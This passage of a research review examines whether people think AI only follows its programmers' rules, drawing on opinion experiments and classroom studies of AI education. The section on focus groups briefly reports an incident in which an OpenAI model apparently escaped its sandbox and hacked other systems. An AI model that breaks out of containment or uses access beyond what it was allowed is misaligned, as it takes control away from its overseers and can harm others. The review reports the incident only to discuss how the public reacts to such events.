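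0.11 × 0.58 ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

An experiment that compares two equal groups needs a very large sample to detect such a small difference. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the total is about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 8,700 people

Here 1.96 is the standard value for the 5% significance level, and 0.84 is the standard value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The fourth experiment had 1,451 participants, which gave it only about a one-in-five chance. Even together, the three experiments that varied autonomy had only 2,446 participants.

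This is a rough estimate, and the true effect of expecting harm on support for bans could be even smaller than the correlation suggests. Some people distrust new technology in general, which could lead them both to expect harm and to support bans.

Even so, the fourth experiment makes an effect much larger than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. If answers varied as much as they did in the first experiment, 0.1 standard deviations is about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. A short description of an autonomous AI evidently doesn't lead many people to support these bans.

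The choice of bans may be part of the reason. One question was about a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", and another about a ban on developing sentient AI. Someone alarmed by an assistant that changes its own goals has no particular reason to object to AI-enhanced humans, but might want the assistant to have an off switch or be tested independently.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, voters preferred mandatory safety standards to both a ban and no regulation. Someone could make a big change, from wanting no rules to wanting compulsory testing, and still give the same answers to questions about bans.

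Sympathy for Corion may also have offset some of the fear. In the first experiment, autonomy made people more likely to say that AI deserves respect and that damaging it without its consent is wrong. This effect (d = 0.44) was larger than the effect on expected harm. All participants had also just read about Corion's unfair boss. Those who felt sorry for Corion may have been reluctant to ban other advanced machines, but this is only a guess.

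An earlier study, published by Zlotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck in 2017, did find an effect on policy support. According to Pauketat and colleagues, describing a robot as autonomous made people more supportive of halting robotics research and made them see robots as more of a threat to human safety, resources and identity. Halting research is at least as drastic as the bans in the Corion experiments, so people don't reject every drastic policy after reading about an autonomous machine. The results may differ because these participants read about a robot and were asked about robotics, whereas people who read about an office assistant were asked about AI-enhanced humans. It may also matter that robots have bodies, and that in 2017 few people had talked to anything like ChatGPT.

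None of these experiments tests Ruthenis's argument directly. Participants learned what Corion could do, but the quoted descriptions don't mention how its makers built it or whether they understood it. A participant with the programming belief could suppose that programmers had written rules for when Corion should change its goals. They would see Corion as autonomous and still feel reassured that somebody understood it.

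### Telling people about AI's risks

Reading a single article can change people's support for regulation. In May 2024, researchers gave 877 US adults a mock news article about AI's risks, including serious errors, surveillance and students no longer learning to write. On a seven-point scale, these people rated federal regulation of AI 0.21 points more important than did 1,330 others who had read only a definition of AI. Their support for further AI development was 0.67 points lower. Another 829 people read an article about AI's benefits, which did not significantly change how important they thought regulation was.

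Because the researchers assigned the articles at random, this is good evidence that the article about risks caused the change. But that article covered so many risks that we can't tell which ones mattered, and it wasn't about how developers train AI.

Reading about AI may also affect people's views more than being subject to its decisions. In 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 US online workers to sort experts' comments, including some about AI's benefits and some about its dangers. Workers who read these comments changed their views on whether governments should use AI to make decisions, and the change was still there days later. An algorithm assigned some workers their task and a person assigned the others theirs, but this made no detectable difference to the same views.

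In a small pilot study, Noah Wilson had 100 people in the US each read one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. One, which included Ruthenis's point, explained that AI systems pursue their goals too literally and that the inner workings of language models are "inscrutable". The others reported experts' warnings, used an analogy to explain superintelligence, or told a story in which people gradually lose control. After about three minutes of reading, roughly 80% of participants said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

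That figure is probably too high. Wilson asked people how the text had changed their minds, which suggests that it should have, and no comparison group read about something else. Twenty of the 100 participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. The comparison between the texts is a little more useful, since everyone answered the same leading question. The text on literal goals and inscrutable models had the smallest average effect on support for regulation (1.60 on Wilson's scoring), and the story about losing control had the largest (2.04). With about 25 readers for each text, this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that people find inscrutability especially worrying.

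Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) unintentionally came close to testing Ruthenis's message in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave US adults seven or eight pages to read about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these readers got a version with humanlike wording, such as saying that models "think", and half got a version without it. The final sample of 815 people also included a fifth group.

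The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, including whether they thought people could lose control of AI. This offers some reassurance to teachers who worry that a phrase such as "the model thinks" will immediately frighten students, although hearing such phrases for years could still have an effect.

But both versions of the pages on language models said that nobody fully understands how these models work, so comparing the two versions can't show what effect that information had. Hou and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check whether the 337 people who read about language models became more worried about losing control than the 381 who read about recommendation systems. The test would be imperfect because the two sets of pages differed in many other ways, and the survey didn't ask whether people wanted more regulation.

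The fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The evidence that they had become more worried about losing control was inconclusive. The drop in confidence is also less certain than it looks, because they answered different questions about testing before and after reading.

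If such articles do reduce confidence in testing, they could make readers less likely to support compulsory testing and more likely to support a ban. Researchers who ask only about "regulation" would miss these opposite effects.

Pictures of threatening machines seem to affect opinions of AI less than text does. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a US survey experiment, found that people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, but these didn't change their opinions on developing, funding or banning AI. Most adults have presumably seen such machines many times, so they learn nothing new from another picture.

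People who know less about AI risk may change their minds more when they hear about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The median estimate of this risk, if people develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who had known less about the subject changed their estimates more (a correlation of −0.38). General-education students might therefore change their minds more than specialists would. But people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests, and the survey had no comparison group. Afterward, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but someone can agree with that without supporting a particular law.

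### People who want rules without fearing AI

Seeing AI as autonomous may also have little effect on support for safety rules because most people already support them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal Americans reacted to messages about AI. Whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, participants supported six policies, including government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for crises.

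In the first round, the message relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. The incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risks as far-fetched. Most hadn't heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

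A true story about an AI acting on its own made people take the danger more seriously, as the autonomous Corion did slightly. But the first groups had supported the six policies without hearing the story, so support had little room to grow. Conservatives were also more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. A student might therefore accept a kill switch but reject more regulation.

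Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for messages that would win support for safety rules. It published no figures for how much opinions changed. An experiment could check the result by randomly assigning people to read either the story of the escaped model or one about an AI that made an equally harmful mistake while following its instructions. If both stories raised support for compulsory testing equally, the harm would matter more than the autonomy.

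Stories about AI escaping control don't seem to distract people from the problems AI already causes. If they did, support for rules about those problems could fall. According to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Participants remained highly concerned about current problems even after reading dramatic warnings about the future.

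Supporting a rule in a survey is also much easier than acting on it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 US adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). In each round, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk did worst.

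This method only ranks messages against one another, so the messages about existential risk may still have persuaded some people. They did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. But a student who learns that nobody fully understands AI, and then favors stricter rules, may still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs than one about existential risk.

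## How does teaching change what students believe?

A few hours of teaching can get students to attribute AI's mistakes to its data, but it is much less clear that lessons weaken the programming belief. After one German workshop, students were less likely than before to say that ChatGPT uses rules it has learned itself. A reading exercise, also in Germany, was more successful, but its researchers did not report the size of the change.

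### How an old idea survives a new one

In conceptual change, a learner replaces a basic idea about a subject with one that experts accept. This is harder than learning a fact, because the learner interprets new facts using the old idea. A child who sees flat ground every day and then hears that the Earth is round may picture a flat disc. Similarly, a student who hears that language models need data may imagine that the models look up each answer in that data.

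Marx and colleagues describe two theories of how such ideas change. Stella Vosniadou thinks children begin with a broad framework for a whole subject and gradually refine it. Andrea diSessa thinks intuitive knowledge consists of many small pieces, and that the situation affects which piece a person uses.

If diSessa is right, a student could write in a test that a chatbot learned patterns from data, and a week later ask why the programmers let it be so rude. The student would be sincere both times. The test would bring one idea to mind and the rude reply another, so a good mark wouldn't show that the student had given up the old idea.

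### Why the programming belief might last

The programming belief is partly true, so a student who reads more about AI will keep finding facts that fit it. It also holds for most of the machines students use. When a ticket machine charges the wrong fare, somebody probably entered the wrong price or wrote a faulty rule.

Coding lessons may strengthen students' belief that AI only follows people's instructions. When a student's cartoon cat walks off the screen, the student looks through the instructions, finds the wrong one and corrects it. After a year of this, the student has seen dozens of cases in which the computer did exactly what it was told.

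*Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education* (Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues, 2021) reviews 63 publications and argues that schools should stop treating rule-based programming as the foundation for everything else in computing. It points out that people can only measure a trained model's reliability statistically. A pupil who looked for the wrong instruction in such a model would not find it. The paper also notes that school projects on AI had very often used rule-based systems. Pupils on those projects would have correctly learned that the AI they were using followed written rules.

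The evidence that coding lessons have this effect is mixed. Marx and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Hitron and others, in which students who couldn't explain how a learning system worked fell back on what they knew about ordinary computing. Some assumed that people had programmed all of its behavior. But Marx and colleagues also cite Baldoni and others, who gave Italian fifth- and sixth-graders a robotics course based on traditional computing and found no significant change in their ideas about AI. If coding lessons strongly encouraged the belief that people program everything an AI does, that course would probably have shown it.

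General-education students have usually done less coding than computing students, so if they hold the belief, they may have picked it up from ticket machines and phones rather than from coding.

### Training an image classifier

Marx and colleagues invited four ninth-grade classes to a three-hour workshop about an imaginary museum app that recognizes exhibits. In pairs, the students photographed 3D-printed figurines with a webcam and used the website Teachable Machine to train a model to tell them apart. They tested the model on pictures with other backgrounds and camera angles, worked out why it made mistakes, took better photographs and trained it again. At the end, a teacher explained how one simple kind of model works, and the students played a game about it.

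Before and after the workshop, the students judged statements about how a phone recognizes its owner's face and how ChatGPT writes. The average score of the 83 students who completed both tests rose from 26.4 to 31.0 out of 51. Marx and colleagues express this as a normalized gain, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible:

(31.0 − 26.4) / (51 − 26.4) ≈ 0.19

Researchers usually call anything below 0.3 low. Yet the effect size, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about d = 0.73, which is close to large. Dividing by the spread of individual changes instead would raise it to about 0.96. These figures are consistent because the students improved a good deal compared with how much they differed from one another, but still missed about four in ten marks.

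Students improved most on the topics they had practiced. More of them now understood how developers check a model and that a model learns during training rather than while people use it. They also better understood who selects the training data for ChatGPT.

But the students did not improve significantly on the questions closest to the programming belief, which were about what developers write themselves and what training produces. The belief that a model stores its training data and retrieves it later also persisted after the workshop.

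The students did worse on one point, with fewer of them accepting the correct statement that ChatGPT generates text "using rules it has learned itself". Marx and colleagues suspect that the workshop stressed the developer's role so heavily that students underestimated the system's role. That seems likely, since the students had spent the afternoon as developers, choosing every photograph and deciding when the model was good enough.

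Another possible reason is that the workshop taught students that a model stops learning after training, so the words "learned itself" may have put some of them off. Marx and colleagues also did not find that misconceptions about the model's inner workings had become more common. Some students may therefore have become unsure who makes the rules, without coming to believe that programmers do.

Marx and colleagues also checked whether students who began with more misconceptions learned less. They counted how often each student had chosen wrong statements that came from ordinary computing, such as the programming belief, and how often they had chosen ones that treated AI as humanlike. Together, these counts explained only about 3% of the differences in how much students learned, which could easily be chance. Students can apparently learn how developers collect data and test models while still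 believing that somebody programmed the results, so explaining data to them may not change that belief.

Most of the changes were in answers about ChatGPT, although the students had trained a model on pictures, a task much closer to face recognition than to ChatGPT. Marx and colleagues cite an earlier Finnish study in which sixth-graders struggled to connect Teachable Machine with the apps they used at home. A teacher may therefore have to tell students explicitly that a phone's face recognition also learned from examples.

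### Training a small language model

In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Nicolas Pope and Matti Tedre describe a similar activity with text. Their first-year students in Finland trained a very small language model in a web browser as homework. They could choose the training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare. Within minutes, the model's output changed from random characters into something more like language.

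The share of students who blamed training data for language models' mistakes rose from 13% before the homework to 38% after it, and mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10. The rest of the course probably doesn't explain these changes, because it had not yet covered machine learning. But the students answered the same questions twice, and some may have looked up the answer in between.

Students often wrote that the training data was too small or the training too short. This was a good explanation for the model in their browser, which had only a few million numbers and a few minutes of training, but it is a poor one for ChatGPT, whose developers used far more of both. The students had learned to consider the training data, but some may have wrongly applied the same explanation to ChatGPT.

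Pope and Tedre did not ask who controls a language model. Their activity would be a good opportunity to ask, because a student who trains a model on Shakespeare chooses all the text it learns from but doesn't choose the sentences it produces.

### Programming Alexa

Programming an AI assistant might strengthen the programming belief, since students see their own instructions carried out. In *Alexa, Can I Program You?*, Van Brummelen, Tabunshchyk and Heng (2021) taught 47 students aged 11 to 18, from US schools with many low-income families, to program Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The students met online for two and a half hours a day on five consecutive days. They fitted together blocks of code so that Alexa would answer greetings or multiply two numbers, and then designed their own projects. They also learned how an assistant that follows rules differs from one that uses machine learning.

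After students learned how Alexa worked, their average rating of its intelligence rose from 5.6 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and they felt closer to it (3.5, up from 3.0). The researchers had expected Alexa to seem less intelligent and less humanlike, but ratings of how alive and how humanlike it was did not change significantly. The study had fewer than 50 students, so it could have missed a small change, but it found no sign of a large drop.

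Van Brummelen and colleagues suggest that students were more impressed by Alexa because it was more complicated than they had thought. They also suggest that students felt close to Alexa because it had seemed independent at first but now depended on their work. People often feel attached to things they have made, as the women who built their own AI companions did.

The students also described AI in their own words. After the workshop, they more often mentioned learning, and fewer of them described an assistant's responses as pre-programmed. The belief that responses are pre-programmed may therefore have weakened, even though the students had been programming all week. This evidence is weak because the researchers compared how often ideas came up without testing whether the differences could be due to chance, and 45 students answered before the workshop but only 38 afterward.

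The lessons on machine learning may have offset the effect of the coding. A student who writes Alexa's reply to "hello" has programmed that reply, but models that Amazon trained turn the sound of "hello" into a word. Without those lessons, students could reasonably conclude that the whole assistant works like their own few blocks of code.

### Challenging the belief directly

A conceptual change text names a common mistake, explains what is wrong with it and then gives the accepted account. One about the belief that ChatGPT's answers are programmed might begin, "You may think that somebody at the company wrote down what ChatGPT should say." Kreinsen, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Conceptual Change regarding Artificial Intelligence in Computer Science Education*, tried such a text with 76 German students in grades 10 and 11, split into an experimental group and a control group.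 Students who worked with the text ended up agreeing more with the idea it presented.

Marx and colleagues report that the improvement was in the programming belief and was statistically significant. Because the study had a control group, it is the best evidence that a lesson can affect the belief. But Kreinsen and colleagues warn that questions remain about the validity of their own results. Students who have just read that an idea is correct may agree with it because they remember the text, or because they can tell what the researchers want.

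Kreinsen and colleagues call the texts a promising way of "expanding" students' conceptions. "Expanding" may be a more accurate word than "changing", because students can agree more with a new idea without agreeing less with the old one. A student who now accepts that models learn from data could still think that programmers wrote the important parts.

Teachers can also challenge the belief through conversation. Marx and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a five-day AI summer camp for middle-school students in the United States. Researchers filmed 14 volunteers, most of whom were already interested in computing. At the start, some students thought that AI is programmed with its intelligence in advance and doesn't need data. Teachers kept asking them to justify their claims, and also had teams train tic-tac-toe programs to play one another. Some teams clicked at random to produce plenty of data,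 and lost to a team that had played carefully.

By the end, one student defined AI as machines that learn from trial and error, labels that people supply, or similarities in data. The study had few students and no scores, so it can show that such a change is possible but not how often it happens.

The camp also shows how hard it is to decide which beliefs a lesson should encourage. The researchers considered "AI can think by itself" naive when students used it to define AI, but counted it as progress when a student used it to distinguish AI from simple automation. They also counted it as progress when students wrote that AI cannot learn by itself, so a student could reasonably have left the camp unsure whether AI does anything by itself.

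### Ideas that survive a lesson

Bahr reports that some ideas about AI seem to persist even after teaching, citing his own research with seventh-graders. The references published by Media & Learning (2026) list this research as a paper for a computing education conference in Aachen in March 2026. One persistent idea he and his colleagues documented is that programmers understand exactly how AI reaches its conclusions. A lesson that corrects the programming belief could leave this idea unchanged. In the article, Bahr doesn't say how many students kept the idea or how long after the lessons he asked them.

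Beliefs like these can persist even when group averages change. *Almighty ChatGPT?* examined whether gifted pupils in grades 6 to 8 think that generative AI knows everything. The share who thought so fell from 20% in 2023 to 16% in 2024, but when the researchers followed individual pupils over the year, they found no overall change. The fall came from differences in which pupils were in each year's group.

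The same problem affects studies that don't match each student's answers from before and after a lesson. *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one-day workshops at three state schools, using anonymous surveys. There were usable surveys from 205 students before the workshops and 163 afterward. If the students who didn't hand in a second survey were the least interested, the average would have risen even if nobody had learned anything.

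After the Australian workshops, students rated their knowledge of AI and their understanding of how people train it much higher than before. The effect sizes (r) were 0.45 and 0.40, where 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Their attitudes hardly differed. They were slightly more worried about AI's effect on jobs (r = 0.11), and there was no statistically significant difference in how likely they were to expect AI to be good for society.

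Bergh and colleagues also asked students which everyday tools use AI. The share who said Netflix does rose from 39% to 66%, so students had learned to recognize AI where they had overlooked it. But about three in ten said a calculator uses AI, both before and after. These students may not have understood the difference between programming and training, even if they rated their own understanding highly.

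In an Austrian activity, people play the neurons of a network and pass signals to one another. TU Wien's *Contributions to WiPSCE 2026* (2026) reports as the main result that 78 participants felt significantly more competent at "creating AI" afterward. They may well have been more competent, but their self-ratings don't show what they thought a neural network was.

### University courses for all subjects

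University courses open to students in any subject are the closest match to general education, but evaluators seldom ask what those students believe about AI. In fall 2023, the University of Texas at Austin offered a one-credit course of 14 weekly online lectures that assumed no technical knowledge. Biswas, Fussell and colleagues report in *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* that 788 people signed up, most of them staff and other auditors. Of the 132 undergraduates, 80 were in the College of Natural Sciences, so humanities students were a minority even in this course.

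The lectures covered more of the subject than most workshops do, including machine learning, language models and a session on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The final survey drew 145 responses, and 73% of respondents said they would be likely to recommend the course. Respondents also reported whether the course had cleared up a misconception about AI, but were not asked which one. A student could truthfully have answered yes after giving up the belief that robots were about to take over and, in its place, concluding that AI only follows its programming.

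Biswas and colleagues mention a seven-hour course that Kong, Cheung and Zhang designed for Hong Kong university students from a range of subjects. One evaluation of this kind of program, listed in the bibliography of *AI Literacy in K-12 and Higher Education* (2025), concerns students' "conceptual understanding, literacy, empowerment and ethical awareness". Only conceptual understanding is likely to involve the difference between programming and training, and a student could understand that difference well and still misjudge how far people control the result of training.

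Newer courses give non-specialists more to do. *From Understanding to Creation* (2026) describes a semester-long course at George Mason University that has no entry requirements and enrolls up to 40 undergraduates at a time, most of them from outside STEM. Students evaluate AI systems and build their own tools. The paper examines whether such students have the skills to do this work, but they would also be ideal students to ask about the programming belief before and after the course.

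*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) asked students in weeks 1 and 13 how confident they were, and warns that the results are not causal evidence that the course worked. *The World of AI* (2025) came closer to the subject by asking first-year engineering students how their understanding of AI and traditional programming had changed. Students are poor judges of this because they have to remember what they thought several weeks earlier. The paper also compares a survey from before the course with marks for a presentation at the end, but those marks can't show that beliefs changed.

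Students who are more confident about their knowledge of AI may not know more about it. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), a paper on teaching through AI's errors, compared students' ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on five multiple-choice questions. Students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39). The published statistics suggest that the comparison included only about a dozen students, so the result could easily be chance, but it is consistent with the Rutgers survey, where daily users thought they understood AI much better than they did.

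### Comparing the methods

The studies differ in what they asked and how soon they asked it, which makes it hard to say which method works best.

| Study | Method | Question closest to the programming belief | Control group | Tested again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and colleagues | Training an image model | Do developers write the model's rules? | No | Right after the workshop |
| Pope and Tedre | Training a language model | Why do language models make mistakes? | No | Within a one-week unit |
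| Van Brummelen and colleagues | Programming an assistant | What is AI? | No | End of the last day |
| Kreinsen and colleagues | Reading a corrective text | Agreement with ideas about AI | Yes | After the lesson |
| Bergh and colleagues | One-day workshop | Do you understand how AI is trained? | No | Same day |
| Biswas and colleagues | Weekly lectures | Did the course clear up a misconception? | No | End of the course |

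None of these questions is about whether people could predict, correct or stop an AI system. The results are also all short-term, and students who answer correctly soon after being taught may return to their old answers by the end of the semester.

According to Marx and colleagues, Hitron and others compared versions of the same lesson that varied in how much of the machine-learning process children could see and carry out. Only the children with access to the whole process became much better at explaining how the system used data. This supports having students label examples and test a model themselves, but the finding concerns understanding of data, not beliefs about control.

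*How do machines learn?* (2024) also suggests that practical work helps some students more than others. Participants answered "What is machine learning?" before and after a hands-on course. About a third changed their answer to one about teaching a computer with examples or humans training it. But of the twelve whose first answers fit none of the main categories, two called machine learning "a computer program" after the course and four still had no clear answer. The programming belief is hard to correct partly because "a computer program" is partly right.

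Discussing AI's failures seems a natural way to teach about control, since nobody wanted them, but it could also reinforce the programming belief. A student who holds that belief already attributes failures to a programmer's mistake, and a teacher who calls a chatbot's false answer a "bug" would confirm it. The class would also have to discuss what an engineer could do about the error and whether correcting it would change other answers, as with the small spam filter.

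A sensible lesson would probably have students train a small model, which gives them something to explain, and then use a corrective text or a teacher's questions to address the belief that the activity doesn't change. Marx and colleagues recommend something similar, with more direct attention to misconceptions and a clearer explanation of what the model learns on its own. Nobody appears to have tested the combination against either part alone.

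### Can a lesson against anthropomorphism strengthen the programming belief?

Teachers have good reason to tell students that a chatbot's friendly tone doesn't prove it has feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that educators recommend keeping humanlike terms out of teaching materials, and adds that people need accurate, accessible mental models of AI. If a lesson removes the humanlike explanation without replacing it, students may turn to the other explanation they know, that somebody programmed the machine.

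The German workshop gives some reason to worry about this. Its students became less willing to say that ChatGPT had learned its own rules, and Marx and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which students also saw AI as less autonomous after lessons. But these lessons were mainly about how AI works, not about whether it has feelings. Seeing AI as less autonomous can also be an improvement, for instance in a student who thought chatbots choose their own training data.

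After training their own models in the Finnish homework, students were less likely to explain errors in humanlike terms and expressed fewer other misconceptions. Many used another explanation, that the model had learned from data.

Lessons against anthropomorphism can also go too far. Bahr tells readers that today's leading models are "just stochastic parrots with good marketing", and that a chatbot that says it is hungry is only repeating what occurs most in its data. A chatbot's claim to be hungry is no evidence of hunger, but a model that works out the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas is doing more than repeating what is most common in its data. A student who accepts the parrot comparison may conclude that AI can't do anything its makers haven't already seen. That conclusion is close to the programming belief and is no better as a guide to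 what an AI agent might do.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by randomly assigning general-education classes to one of three lessons: one explaining that chatbots have no wishes, one also explaining that nobody writes a rule for each reply, and one on an unrelated subject. They could ask students before the lesson, right after it and a semester later whether the chatbot wants anything, whether somebody wrote a rule for its reply, and whether the company could guarantee that it never gives a similar reply again. If the first lesson made students more likely than the unrelated one to say that somebody wrote a rule for the reply, teachers would know that they need to explain training whenever they explain that AI isn't a person.
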